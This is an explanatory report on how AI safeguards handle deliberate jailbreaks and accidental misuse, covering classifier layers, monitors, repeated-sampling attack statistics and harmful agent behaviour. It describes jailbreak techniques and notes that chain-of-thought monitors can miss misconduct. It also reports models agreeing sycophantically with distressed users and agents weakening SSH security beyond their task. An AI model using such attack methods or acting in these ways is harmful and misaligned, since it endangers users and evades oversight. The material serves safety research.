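# How AI safeguards hold up against deliberate circumvention and accidental misuse

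## What are AI safeguards, and who runs into them?

An AI safeguard is a technical measure meant to stop an AI system from producing or doing something harmful. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that have learned from enormous amounts of text to answer questions, write software and, increasingly, carry out tasks on a computer as agents. The same skills can help someone write malicious software or hurt themselves, so developers train the models to refuse certain requests and surround them with filters, monitoring and limits on access. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, defines safeguards as technical interventions that keep users from eliciting harmful information or actions from a model.

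That wording fits a user who is trying to get something better than it fits a person who comes to harm without seeking it, and safeguards have to deal with both. In deliberate circumvention, a user tries to get past a safeguard they know or suspect is there. In accidental misuse, using a system leads to harmful output or action, although the user neither sought the harm nor tried to bypass anything.

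The basic safeguards are a few years old. Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse*, a GPT-4-era overview for policymakers, listed refusal training, filters on inputs and outputs, removal of harmful material from training data, and restrictions on users flagged by monitoring. Developers have since added more layers and connected them, so one layer now often passes doubtful cases to the next.

### One request, from login to later review

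A woman who maintains a small clinic's software might ask an AI system to search the source code for security holes. Her request is dual use, which means that the same help can serve legitimate or harmful ends. A list of holes is as useful to an attacker as to someone who wants to fix them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses nearly the same example to explain why it does not block everything related to cybersecurity. Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, arrange their layers of safeguards somewhat differently, but at either company her request would go through roughly the following layers.

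Access rules determine which version of the system a user gets before they make a request. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes one underlying model offered at two levels of protection. Fable is available to everyone with the full set of safeguards, while Mythos is available to selected security and infrastructure organisations with some safeguards lifted. OpenAI runs comparable schemes for security specialists and life-science organisations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) allows members narrowly scoped help with dual-use work, but monitoring continues and the most dangerous categories remain blocked. Access rules are based on identity, employer, declared purpose and past conduct. They don't take account of the current request, and they can't distinguish an account's owner from someone using a stolen login.

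The administrator has no special status, so her message goes to the public version, where an input classifier checks it. A classifier is a separate, usually smaller AI system that reads inputs, outputs or internal signals and blocks or flags what it classifies as harmful. For this purpose, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four bands: prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use, and benign work such as debugging. On most interfaces, a less capable model answers flagged requests in Fable's place, so a flag need not lead to a refusal.

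How a request is classified can change from one release to the next. Fable 5 blocked a large share even of low-risk dual-use requests. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5.1 lets anyone look for flaws in source code but still blocks the same search in compiled programs, which is more often an attacker's technique. The administrator's request would therefore probably get through. If the classifier blocked it anyway, that would be a false positive, meaning a harmless request that a safeguard blocks. Anthropic deliberately accepts some false positives by tuning its classifiers to block safe requests that are close to dangerous ones. An input classifier can use only the wording and topic of her request, so it cannot verify that she works for the clinic or determine what she will do with the list.

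The next safeguard is the model's own refusal training. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes the usual two stages. Once a model has learned to continue text from books and websites, its developer first trains it on prompts with preferred answers. A scoring system, built from the judgements of humans or another AI model, then rates the model's answers, and further training makes poorly rated kinds of answers less likely, though no line of code forbids them.

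The model works from the whole conversation, unlike a quick topic filter, and can answer only the safe part of a request. But it cannot check what she writes about herself, and on its own it has no record of what she asked elsewhere. OpenAI partly compensates with a system that carries warning signs between conversations. It also trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of September 2026, with a second, stricter refusal boundary that it can switch on for accounts it considers risky. For biological risks, it trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers, so that the two are less likely to fail on the same input.

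Other systems monitor the model's computation while it produces an answer. Patterns in the model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network, can indicate harmful content before that content exists as text. Anthropic uses a detector called a probe to screen the activations for all traffic. The probe sends anything that looks related to cybersecurity to a larger classifier, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block it. OpenAI uses activation classifiers for higher-risk cases. When one of them fires, the text on the user's screen pauses until a second check either blocks the answer or lets it continue. Developers have to fit these detectors to each model separately because the patterns differ between models. Detectors of harmful content are also of little use when the content is ordinary and only the purpose is bad.

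Many models also write out their intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. OpenAI has a monitor that reads this text together with the model's actions. It looks for misconduct by the model more than by the user, such as an agent making destructive changes nobody asked for or transferring private data without permission. This layer is important for accidental misuse because the user has done nothing that a misuse filter would catch. However, the monitor runs while the model works, so the damage may happen before the monitor catches it, and OpenAI acknowledges that the written reasoning can omit the part that would reveal the misconduct.

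If the administrator had asked the system to repair the holes as well as find them, there would be more stages at which to check its work. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) assigns controls to each stage of an agent's work: filters on incoming documents, a comparison of the plan with the task's limits, and permission gates and sealed-off computing environments when the agent acts. These controls limit what an agent can do, whatever its reason for doing it, but they don't protect against harmful actions that its permissions allow.

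An output classifier checks the model's answer, which leaves less guesswork about what a request would have led to. OpenAI uses the same two-step system for prompts and answers. A fast classifier determines only whether the content touches biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. A slower reasoning model then matches the answer to a category in a catalogue of threats and blocks it if it counts as high risk. However, a single answer does not show how it fits into a larger plan, and OpenAI warns that a user can combine steps that are each permissible, across sessions, accounts and products, into something harmful.

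Later review of the account is the layer best placed to find such combinations. Anthropic keeps all traffic to its most capable class of models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks that stretch over many requests. OpenAI sends accounts above a certain risk threshold to a deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer, which can lead to anything from closer monitoring to a ban. A reviewer has the history that the earlier layers lacked, but cannot take back an answer the user already has. If a business serves many customers through one account, the reviewer may also be unable to tell them apart unless the business attaches an identifier to each.

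All of this applies only when the developer runs the model on its own computers. Clifford points out that someone who downloads a model can often switch off the filters around it by changing a few lines of code.

### From the harmless question to the automated search

The clinic's administrator is at one end of the range of users. Her main trouble with safeguards is false positives, but a harmless request can also go wrong when no filter is involved. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping agent that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43. They call this the errant tool problem and distinguish it from the bad tool problem, in which the agent does exactly what a malicious person wants.

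The vulnerable person whose conversation drifts is a little further along. He may start by describing a bad week at work and, many messages later, mention thoughts of suicide. OpenAI builds test conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the danger, but the conversation as a whole does. Such a user has not tried to get around the safeguards, and for much of the conversation there may have been nothing to refuse.

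Other people make plain harmful requests, asking openly and without any trick. These are the most obvious requests for developers to train a model to refuse.

Other people disguise their requests. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Suppose a tutoring program gives hints but never solutions, and a pupil gets a solution by asking for a short play in which a teacher reads it aloud. If the same trick works for nearly every exercise in the book, it is the equivalent of a universal jailbreak, a reusable jailbreak that works on most harmful requests in a domain. Many people who use a jailbreak copied it from a public website. A skilled attacker studies each refusal and changes approach, and an automated search uses another AI model to do the same. Developers run such searches as part of red-teaming, which means testing a system by attacking it with permission.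 In one of Anthropic's tests, the attacking model is told about every block and can go back to an earlier point in the conversation to try another approach.

| User | Seeks something harmful? | Tries to get past a safeguard? |
|---|---|---|
| Person with a harmless request | No | No |
| Vulnerable person whose conversation drifts | Not at first | No |
| Person who makes a plain harmful request | Yes | No |
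| Person who copies a public trick | Usually | Yes, with borrowed means |
| Skilled attacker | Yes, unless red-teaming | Yes, and adapts |
| Automated search | Depends on who runs it | Yes, many times over |

"Accidental" and "deliberate" describe the top and bottom rows of this table well enough. In the middle rows, people either want harm but don't try to get around the safeguard, as with a plain harmful request, or try to get around it without wanting harm. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes casual users who feed a system adversarial inputs out of curiosity or for fun, and cites Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that failed in 2016, as a case where this went wrong.

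People also move within the range. MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds tests for AI systems, used three types of user in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024): a typical adult, an unsophisticated adult with malicious aims, and an unsophisticated adult at risk of self-harm. Its researchers conceded that few real people are purely vulnerable or purely malicious and that a prompt does not always show what its writer intends. The next version, *AILuminate* (2025), instead classified users by how they ask. "Naive" users ask directly, whether they are malicious or in distress, while "knowledgeable" users add a misleading context, such as a claim to be a safety researcher. That version does not cover expert attackers who adjust their prompts as they go.

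Sorting by method is useful because a tester can identify the method from the prompt. It also lets testers count plain harmful requests separately from jailbreaks and accidents. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system gives a harmful answer to 1 in 100 plain harmful requests and to 50 in 100 jailbreaks. A test with equal numbers of both yields a failure rate of about 25 per cent, while a test of the same system with nine plain requests for every jailbreak yields about 6 per cent. Neither figure is a reliable guide to how the system would fare against an attacker. Counting plain harmful requests as accidents would also be misleading, because the accident rate would then include harmful answers to people who had asked for them.

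### Safety and security

Engineers in other fields have long distinguished safety, which is protection from accidents, from security, which is protection from an opponent who adapts. Qi and colleagues trace the division through aviation, power grids and the nuclear industry, where negotiators dealt with safety and security separately and two communities developed, each with its own laws and practices for sharing information. AI research inherited the division. A US National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems explicitly excluded work on securing them against adversaries, while DARPA, the US military's research agency, separately funded defences against deception. The labels also change, as when the British testers, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, replaced "Safety" with "Security" in their name.

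The two traditions can disagree about whether a given jailbreak is serious. Critics of jailbreak research have argued that when a tricked model explains how to build a bomb, the instructions are too naive to be useful in practice, so there is no safety problem. From a security standpoint, the system was supposed to refuse and an attacker has broken that safeguard, however little the answer was worth. Qi and colleagues see value in studying that failure by itself because the answers are likely to become more dangerous as models improve. The critics have a point about present harm, but whether the safeguard held is a separate measurement from how useful the answer was, and a useless answer does not excuse the failure.

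*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) assigns unintended failures to safety and intentional attacks to security, but concedes that it is hard to decide which of the two a particular misuse belongs to. For example, a user who openly asks for help with something harmful intends the harm but has not attacked the system.

The older distinction is still useful for judging evidence. Qi and colleagues argue that a measure can reduce accidental harm and still fail against an adversary, so testers should assess it separately under each condition. The success of jailbreaks therefore doesn't prove that refusal training and filters are worthless, as people sometimes conclude. Accidents are fairly stable once engineers have identified them, so a large enough sample of ordinary use gives a reasonable estimate of how often they will occur. Such a sample is a poor guide to the risk from an attacker, who looks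 for the weakest point and returns to it. A fault that chance would trigger once in a million uses may work every time for someone who controls what triggers it.

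## Why do safeguards that rarely fail by chance fail under repeated attempts?

A language model computes a probability for each possible next word, picks one partly at random and repeats, so it can refuse a request once and give a harmful answer when the same request is repeated. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a request's elicitation probability, written p below, as the chance that one sampled answer to it is harmful. A tester who sees one refusal learns only that p is less than 1.

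Suppose a system gives n answers, independently of one another, and the request behind answer i has elicitation probability pᵢ. The chance that every answer is harmless is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). The chance of at least one harmful answer is therefore

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

If the chance of failure, p, is one in a million for every request, a test of 1,000 answers will almost certainly find nothing wrong. Among a million answers, the chance of at least one failure is about 63 per cent. A billion answers will contain about 1,000 failures, even if nobody attacks the system. People send language models billions of queries a day (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*), so a billion answers would be less than a day's traffic.

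Measured rates are higher than one in a million. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, counted how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 produced disallowed content in ordinary ChatGPT traffic. Per 100,000 answers, an automated grader found 3.7 that broke the rules on self-harm, 4.6 on extremism and 15.9 on violent wrongdoing. At that rate, a billion answers would include about 37,000 that broke the self-harm rules. The count leaves out business accounts and conversations with attached files. Some of those users had asked for the harmful content, so if the grader is accurate, the accident rate in that traffic was lower than these figures.

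All of these figures are averages over the whole mix of requests a system receives. The worst case is the highest elicitation probability for any request, and the average is a poor guide to it. Suppose every request to one system has an elicitation probability of one in a million, while a second system always gives a harmful answer to one request in a million and never to the others. Ordinary users would see the same failure rate in both. An attacker who has found the request that works on the second system would succeed on the first attempt, but would need about 700,000 attempts on the first system for an even chance of at least one success.

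### Forecasting failures too rare to test for

A developer can test thousands or perhaps millions of requests before release. Even if a million answers contain no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as three in a million, at 95 per cent confidence. Jones and colleagues learn more from a small test by estimating p, the probability of a harmful answer, for each request instead of recording whether one answer was harmful. A request that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000 will usually pass an ordinary test, but its p suggests that similar, untested requests may also produce harmful answers.

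They convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. The score keeps requests in the same order and spreads out the very small probabilities, which would all look like zero on an ordinary scale. They then rely on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. It suggests that, near the top of the range, the logarithm of the share of requests scoring above s is roughly a straight line:

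log(share above s) ≈ c·s + d.

The method fits the line log(share) = cs + d to the ten highest scores in the test, where the share is the fraction of requests that score above s, and extends the line to higher scores. Setting the share to 1/n gives s = −(log n + d)/c, the score that one request in n will exceed. This score is then converted back into a probability.

For example, suppose that one test request in 100 scores above −2, a p of about 0.06 per cent, and one in 1,000 scores above −1.5, a p of about 1.1 per cent. Each tenfold increase in requests has added 0.5 to the score. If the line continues, one request in 10,000 will have a p above 6.6 per cent, and one in 100,000 will have a p above 19 per cent. The developer can therefore expect users to find requests on which the safeguard fails about one time in five, even though the worst request seen in testing had a p of only about 1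 per cent.

Jones and colleagues tested this kind of forecast on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. In most of their tests, the researchers calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes much less work than generating and reading thousands of answers. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, their prediction of the highest probability for any request was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86 per cent of misuse forecasts. Across all the combinations of test size and deployment size they tried, the figure was 72 per cent. A forecast that is too low gives a developer false confidence. Theirs were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

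A factor of ten is still a wide margin, and the forecast depends on only ten data points. The deployments in the experiments were also at most a thousand times the size of the test, but real ones can be millions of times larger.

Applying the method to accidental misuse goes beyond what Jones and colleagues tested. Their misuse requests all sought something harmful, although the sender in this set-up does not adapt them to the model's replies. Their closest test to innocent use was a separate experiment in which a model worked under 100,000 different standing instructions, such as to act as a health assistant, and answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. The mathematics does not depend on what the user wants, but it does require the test requests to come from the same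 mix as the later ones, which is hard to guarantee for millions of people with unpredictable problems.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, showed what happens when that assumption, or the straight line, fails. They took real user prompts marked as toxic in a public collection of chats and forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one of the worse cases it was too low by a factor of about 60, even though the deployment set was only about eight times the size of the test set. This can happen when a rare kind of request is missing from the test. If one prompt in a hundred million is dangerous, a test of a million prompts probably contains none, while a deployment of ten billion contains about a hundred, and a line drawn through the other prompts would not reveal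 them.

Williams and colleagues reduce this problem by testing on real traffic. They take conversations that users had with an older model, have the new model write the next answer and count the failures. Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates they later measured. However, they forecast a rate 21 times too low for a model using the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The approach suits accidents because ordinary users supply the requests, but it can miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

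### The attacker who asks again

The simplest attack is to repeat a refused request. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five small models with freely downloadable weights. They first generated one answer to each request from each model by always choosing the most likely next word, and then sampled 10,000 answers to each request. The table gives the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer.

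| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe in the first column but differ by ten points in the second. The models ran without classifiers or account monitoring. A commercial service that monitors accounts would have many chances to detect a user who sent the same refused request 10,000 times.

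Researchers usually report such results as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests on which an attack obtains a harmful answer. ASR@N is the share on which it does so within N attempts. All N attempts on a request fail with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. Some requests are much harder than others, so p varies, and ASR@N is 1 minus the average of (1 − p)ᴺ over all requests.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the values of p follow a Beta distribution. This is a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, a and b, and whose height at p is proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹. Multiplying by (1 − p)ᴺ only changes the exponent b − 1 to b + N − 1, so the average has an exact form:

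average of (1 − p)ᴺ = [Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)] × [Γ(b + N) / Γ(a + b + N)].

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. For large N, the second bracket is close to N⁻ᵃ. Subtracting from 1 gives

ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)] × N⁻ᵃ.

Feng and colleagues use a = 0.4 and b = 4 in a simulation. With these values, a single attempt succeeds about 9 per cent of the time on average, using the exact average of p, a/(a + b), because the approximation doesn't work for one attempt. The first bracket is about 1.69, so ASR@N is about 73 per cent at 100 attempts and 89 per cent at 1,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts leaves about 40 per cent of the remaining requests unbroken.

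A system that withstands 91 per cent of single attempts can therefore fail on most requests when an attacker keeps trying. Variation between requests slows the attacker down. If every request had the same 9 per cent chance of succeeding on each attempt, 100 attempts at each would succeed on practically all of them. In the example, many requests have a p very close to zero and take many more attempts. The exponent a is smaller when there are more such requests.

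To test the formula, Feng and colleagues ran three kinds of automated attack on 159 harmful requests, against Llama-3.1-8B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. They estimated a from 100 attempts per request and used it to predict ASR@1000. The predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a baseline that took each request's observed success rate as its true p. The baseline errs because it sets p to zero for a request with no successes in 100 attempts, though the true p may be one in 500.

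Which attack worked better also depended on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that generates prompts with a specially trained model did better on the first attempt than one that randomly alters letters and capitals. The random attack had overtaken it by 15 attempts, and at 1,000 it had succeeded on about 93 per cent of requests, compared with 75 per cent for the trained model, according to one of the two judges used. A developer who tested only one attempt per request would have misjudged which attack was the greater threat under repeated attempts.

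Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the formula. In experiments on small open models, with up to 10,000 attempts per prompt, the exponent changed as N grew. Biroli argues that the chances of success look log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. A log-normal distribution has fewer nearly unbreakable requests than a Beta distribution. If so, an attacker with a very large budget does better than Feng and colleagues' formula predicts. Their own results lean slightly that way, since nine of their twelve forecasts for 1,000 attempts were too low. The disagreement matters most for extrapolating far beyond the data. For extrapolations within a factor of ten, the simpler formula was accurate enough to be useful.

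Both results depend on how a judge, usually another AI model, decides that an answer is harmful. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 2-7B 50 harmful requests 100 times each, with identical wording. A crude check that looked only for common refusal phrases counted a failure on every request. A judge that also rated how specific and convincing the answers were counted failures on 50 per cent, and some of the answers that only the crude check had counted were incoherent or off topic. Repeated attempts give the judge, as well as the model, more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly marks one in 100 harmless answers as harmful, it will report at least one failure on about 63 per cent of requests tried 100 times, even if the model never fails. Studies that report high success after thousands of attempts therefore need a very accurate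 judge, and their exact percentages deserve some suspicion.

### Choosing the request

The attacker described so far is like an unusually persistent ordinary user who keeps trying at fixed odds. Real attackers can also change p by choosing what to ask and learning from each answer.

Even innocent rewording has a large effect. Angell and colleagues had a language model paraphrase 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to defeat the safeguards, and the probability of a harmful answer often shifted by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19 per cent with the worst paraphrase. Getting a harmful answer would take about a million attempts on average with the original and about five with the paraphrase. Ordinary users also phrase things in many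 ways, so some will use a bad wording by chance, but they have no reason to look for one or to use it again.

Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, measured how much an attacker gains by choosing a prompt deliberately rather than repeating the same request. They picked four open models that refused all 100 test requests when giving their most likely answer, then added up the probability of harmful replies among the most likely ways an answer could begin. This probability ranged from 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.211 for Mistral-7B. They then put each request into 18 known jailbreak templates and kept the most effective. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probability rose from 0.004 to 0.907. At 0.004, an attacker who only repeated the request would need about 170 attempts for an even chance of a harmful reply. With the best template, one attempt would usually be enough. Llama-3.1-8B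 rose only to 0.144, so the gain from choosing a template depends heavily on the model.

Those templates were a fixed list, but Kapoor and colleagues also ran an adaptive automated search, limited to 12 queries to the target per run. It obtained a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B in 57 per cent of runs. Angell and colleagues needed thousands of repetitions to get comparable results from the same model. The two studies used different requests and judges, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is far too large for these differences to explain all of it.

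Repeated sampling therefore understates what an adaptive attacker can do. The formulas of Feng and colleagues and of Biroli assume that attempts are independent, and Biroli excludes attacks that refine their prompts step by step. Jones and colleagues also warn that adversaries may tailor their requests to the model. Independence is a more reasonable assumption for accidental misuse, because most people who get a harmful answer by chance aren't building on the failures of others. The risk from an attacker depends on the highest probability of success per attempt, p, that they can find within their budget. This can be close to 1 even when the system's average p is tiny.

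A single success may be worth little to the attacker, though, because someone who lacks the knowledge to do harm unaided may also be unable to tell which of 100 answers is correct. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), researchers at the chip company Qualcomm, calculate the chance that k attempts in a row all succeed as the average of pᵏ. In the example with a = 0.4 and b = 4, the attacker gets at least one harmful answer to 73 per cent of requests within 100 attempts, but the chance of getting two harmful answers in a row to a given request is only about 2.4 per cent, and of three about 0.9 per cent.

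The experiments by Monteuuis and colleagues support this less than they first seem to. Measured success fell by 12 to 24 percentage points when the judge had to give ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one. The drop disappeared when the researchers removed the judge's randomness, so it came from inconsistent verdicts and doesn't show that the models' help was unreliable. The tests also covered only open models with fairly weak safety training.

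How consistently a prompt must get past a safeguard depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who wants one abusive message needs the prompt to work only once. A long technical project requires many correct answers, so an attacker would look for a prompt that works every time. Attackers can select for such prompts during the search. When Monteuuis and colleagues kept only prompts that had passed ten checks in a row, the share that later passed ten more rose by 12 to 30 percentage points.

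## How do ordinary users come to harm without trying to bypass anything?

Most people who use an AI system never try to bypass its safeguards. Some still come to harm when a chatbot gives a bad answer to someone who is distressed or mistaken, or when an agent does damage while carrying out a reasonable task. In both cases, the request may contain nothing that a filter could sensibly block.

### How a conversation goes wrong

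Suppose a man tells a chatbot he has lost his job and can't sleep, and an hour later asks about the maximum dose of his sleeping tablets. Most people who ask this want the information in the packet's leaflet, but from him the question may be a warning sign. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) makes the same point about requests that look ordinary alone but mean something different after earlier signs of distress.

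Anthropic acknowledges that users' intentions in conversations about suicide are often ambiguous and that the right response is not always clear. The model has to guess what the user intends, as a person reading the same messages might. Even a well-meant answer can be the wrong one. In Anthropic's tests, when simulated users described restricting their food, Claude Fable 5.1 still tended to work out calorie figures, mostly in answers that urged them to eat more. Someone with an eating disorder may treat such a figure as a limit.

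Other bad answers come from a model agreeing too readily. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like agreement, so a model can learn to go along with whatever the user believes. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes a user who has gone two nights without sleep and enthusiastically says he is invincible and can drive around the clock. A chatbot that treats this as play, or explores it with curiosity, may strengthen a dangerous belief without giving any harmful instructions. OpenAI has admitted that GPT-4o, an earlier ChatGPT model, sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

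Anthropic's reviewers found a subtler form of agreement in Fable 5.1. Its answers consistently discouraged self-harm and directed users to other people for support, but some also accepted that self-harm can bring relief, or endorsed a user's fears about seeking help. A filter for dangerous instructions would not flag any of these answers.

OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that its safeguards work more reliably in short, common exchanges, and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT may recommend a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but much later in the conversation give an answthat the safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI did not explain the cause in detail. One plausible contributor is that a model generates each reply from the whole conversation, including its own earlier replies. A small concession can then make the next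 one more likely, while the original warning sign makes up less and less of the text. Anthropic's reviewers saw a similar pattern in Fable 5.1, which sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set.

Maria and Matt Raine, a California couple, were suing OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, when the company admitted that its safety controls "degrade." The Raines say that ChatGPT assisted in his suicide, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*. Whether he circumvented safeguards is in dispute. OpenAI has since reported that a court coordinated a number of mental health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding in California.

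### How often the answers fail

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of crisis in a given week. About 0.15 per cent, or 1,500 in every million, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07 per cent (700 per million) show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15 per cent (1,500 per million) show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some users fall into more than one group. OpenAI warns that such conversations are hard to detect and that the estimates may change significantly.

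These figures count people in difficulty, many of whom presumably got good answers. Williams and colleagues found that 3.7 per 100,000 answers in ordinary ChatGPT traffic broke the self-harm rules, but that rate is an average over all users. Combining the two kinds of figure gives a rough idea of the risk to vulnerable users. OpenAI estimates that 0.05 per cent of messages, or 50 in 100,000, contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If all 3.7 bad answers were replies to those 50 messages, about 7 per cent of the replies would have broken the rules. The true share is probably lower, since some of the bad answers will have gone to other people. The two measurements also come from different dates and models. Even so, the share could be hundreds of times the average for all users.

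Developers also test how models treat people at risk. In Anthropic's single-message test, the model gets one message about suicide or self-harm and passes if its answer is harmless. In the conversation test, experts describe a user's personality, aims and tactics, and another Claude model plays that user. The tested model passes only if it behaves appropriately throughout the conversation.

Anthropic ran the conversations in two set-ups. One used the bare model, as outside developers get it through the programming interface (API). The other added the system prompt, the standing instructions that Anthropic puts before every conversation on claude.ai, its own chat service. The table gives the pass rates, with margins of error for the conversations.

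| Model | Single message, API | Conversation, API | Conversation, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 99.30% | 60% (±14) | 94% (±7) |
| Opus 5 | 99.28% | 69% (±9) | 90% (±9) |
| Sonnet 5 | 98.80% | 63% (±10) | 90% (±6) |
| Fable 5 | 99.34% | 58% (±14) | 100% |

The margins are too wide to rank the models, but all four score much lower in conversations than on single messages. A longer exchange gives a model more chances to fail, but this explains only part of the drop. If each of Fable 5.1's answers independently had a 99.3 per cent chance of being harmless, a conversation of 20 answers would have an 87 per cent chance of containing no harmful ones. That chance would fall to 60 per cent only after about 73 answers. Unless the test conversations were very long, their later messages must have been harder to answer well than isolated ones, or the grading stricter. Both are likely, because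 the simulated users gradually steer the model towards harm and "appropriate" is a broader standard than "harmless".

For the same reason, the table is not a forecast that 40 per cent of distressed people will get a bad answer. Most of them aren't steering the conversation on purpose, and Anthropic ran these tests without the classifiers and monitoring it uses in production.

OpenAI reported a much better figure in October 2025, but its conversations and grading differ too much from Anthropic's to compare the results. It estimated that its latest models stayed over 95 per cent reliable in long conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures. Both companies also tested their own models against their own standards. OpenAI did have psychiatrists and psychologists compare answers in 630 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and they found 52 per cent fewer undesired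 answers from the new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o. But experts rating the same answer agreed only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, so even a careful test leaves some answers in dispute.

Evidence from outside the companies is much thinner. *ChatGPT-5 hasn’t fully fixed its most concerning problem*, a Washington Post article reprinted in The Nightly, describes a test in which researchers told ChatGPT that they felt overwhelmed and needed it to listen. It replied with 710 words of advice and never suggested talking to another person. One example cannot establish a failure rate, but it illustrates a kind of failure that counts of prohibited content would miss, because such an answer may not break any rule.

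### When an agent does more than the user asked

Agents can harm a user without writing anything objectionable. *AutoElicit* is an automated method for finding such cases in computer-use agents, which operate a computer by reading the screen, clicking and typing. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines an unintended behaviour as an unsafe one that departs from what the user wanted and arises from a harmless instruction, in a harmless setting, with nobody manipulating the agent. The researchers exclude slips, such as clicking "Delete" instead of "Save", which they expect better models to make less often. They look for cases where the agent works purposefully towards a harmful step because it has misunderstood the task. Their definition is therefore narrower than accidental misuse, which also includes harm caused by slips.

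Their main example concerns SSH, a common way of logging in to a computer over a network. A user asks the agent to set up an account with limited privileges. This requires a change to the computer's SSH settings, which the user wants to apply only to that account. Ambiguous wording leads the agent to conclude that the task requires password logins in general, so it turns them on for the whole machine. The machine is now less well protected than before, because an intruder can try to guess the password of any account. If the new account works as requested, the user has no obvious reason to check the other accounts.

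*AutoElicit* starts from OSWorld, a collection of ordinary computer tasks that developers use to measure agents' capabilities. In the first stage, a language model is given a task and the state of the computer, proposes a harm that could plausibly occur, and slightly rewords the instruction to make that harm more likely. Other models score the new wording, which must resemble something a real user might write, have a reasonable safe interpretation, and not ask for the harm. Several rounds of revision and filtering produced 361 starting variations of 66 tasks.

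In the second stage, an agent carries out the reworded task on a computer while other models summarise and judge its actions. If no harm occurs, a language model examines the attempt and rewrites the instruction. The new instruction must again pass the checks for realism and harmlessness before the agent tries it. This cycle runs up to ten times for each starting variation. The table shows the share of variations that led to harm.

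| Agent | Operating-system tasks | Tasks across several programs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 72.5% of 109 | 60.8% of 194 |
| Operator (OpenAI) | 81.6% of 136 | 67.8% of 171 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 85.0% of 60 | 86.7% of 60 |

These percentages don't measure the chance that an everyday request will go wrong, because the method searches for wordings that cause harm. Between 69 and 86 per cent of its successes came only after it had revised the starting variation. Ordinary users don't keep revising an instruction until the agent behaves unsafely.

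An automated judge also decided what counted as harm. When three researchers checked a sample of the cases it had flagged, they confirmed 79.5 per cent. If that share held for all the flagged cases, the figures for Haiku would fall to about 58 and 48 per cent. The judge rated the outcome as high or critical in severity for only about one in ten of Haiku's variations.

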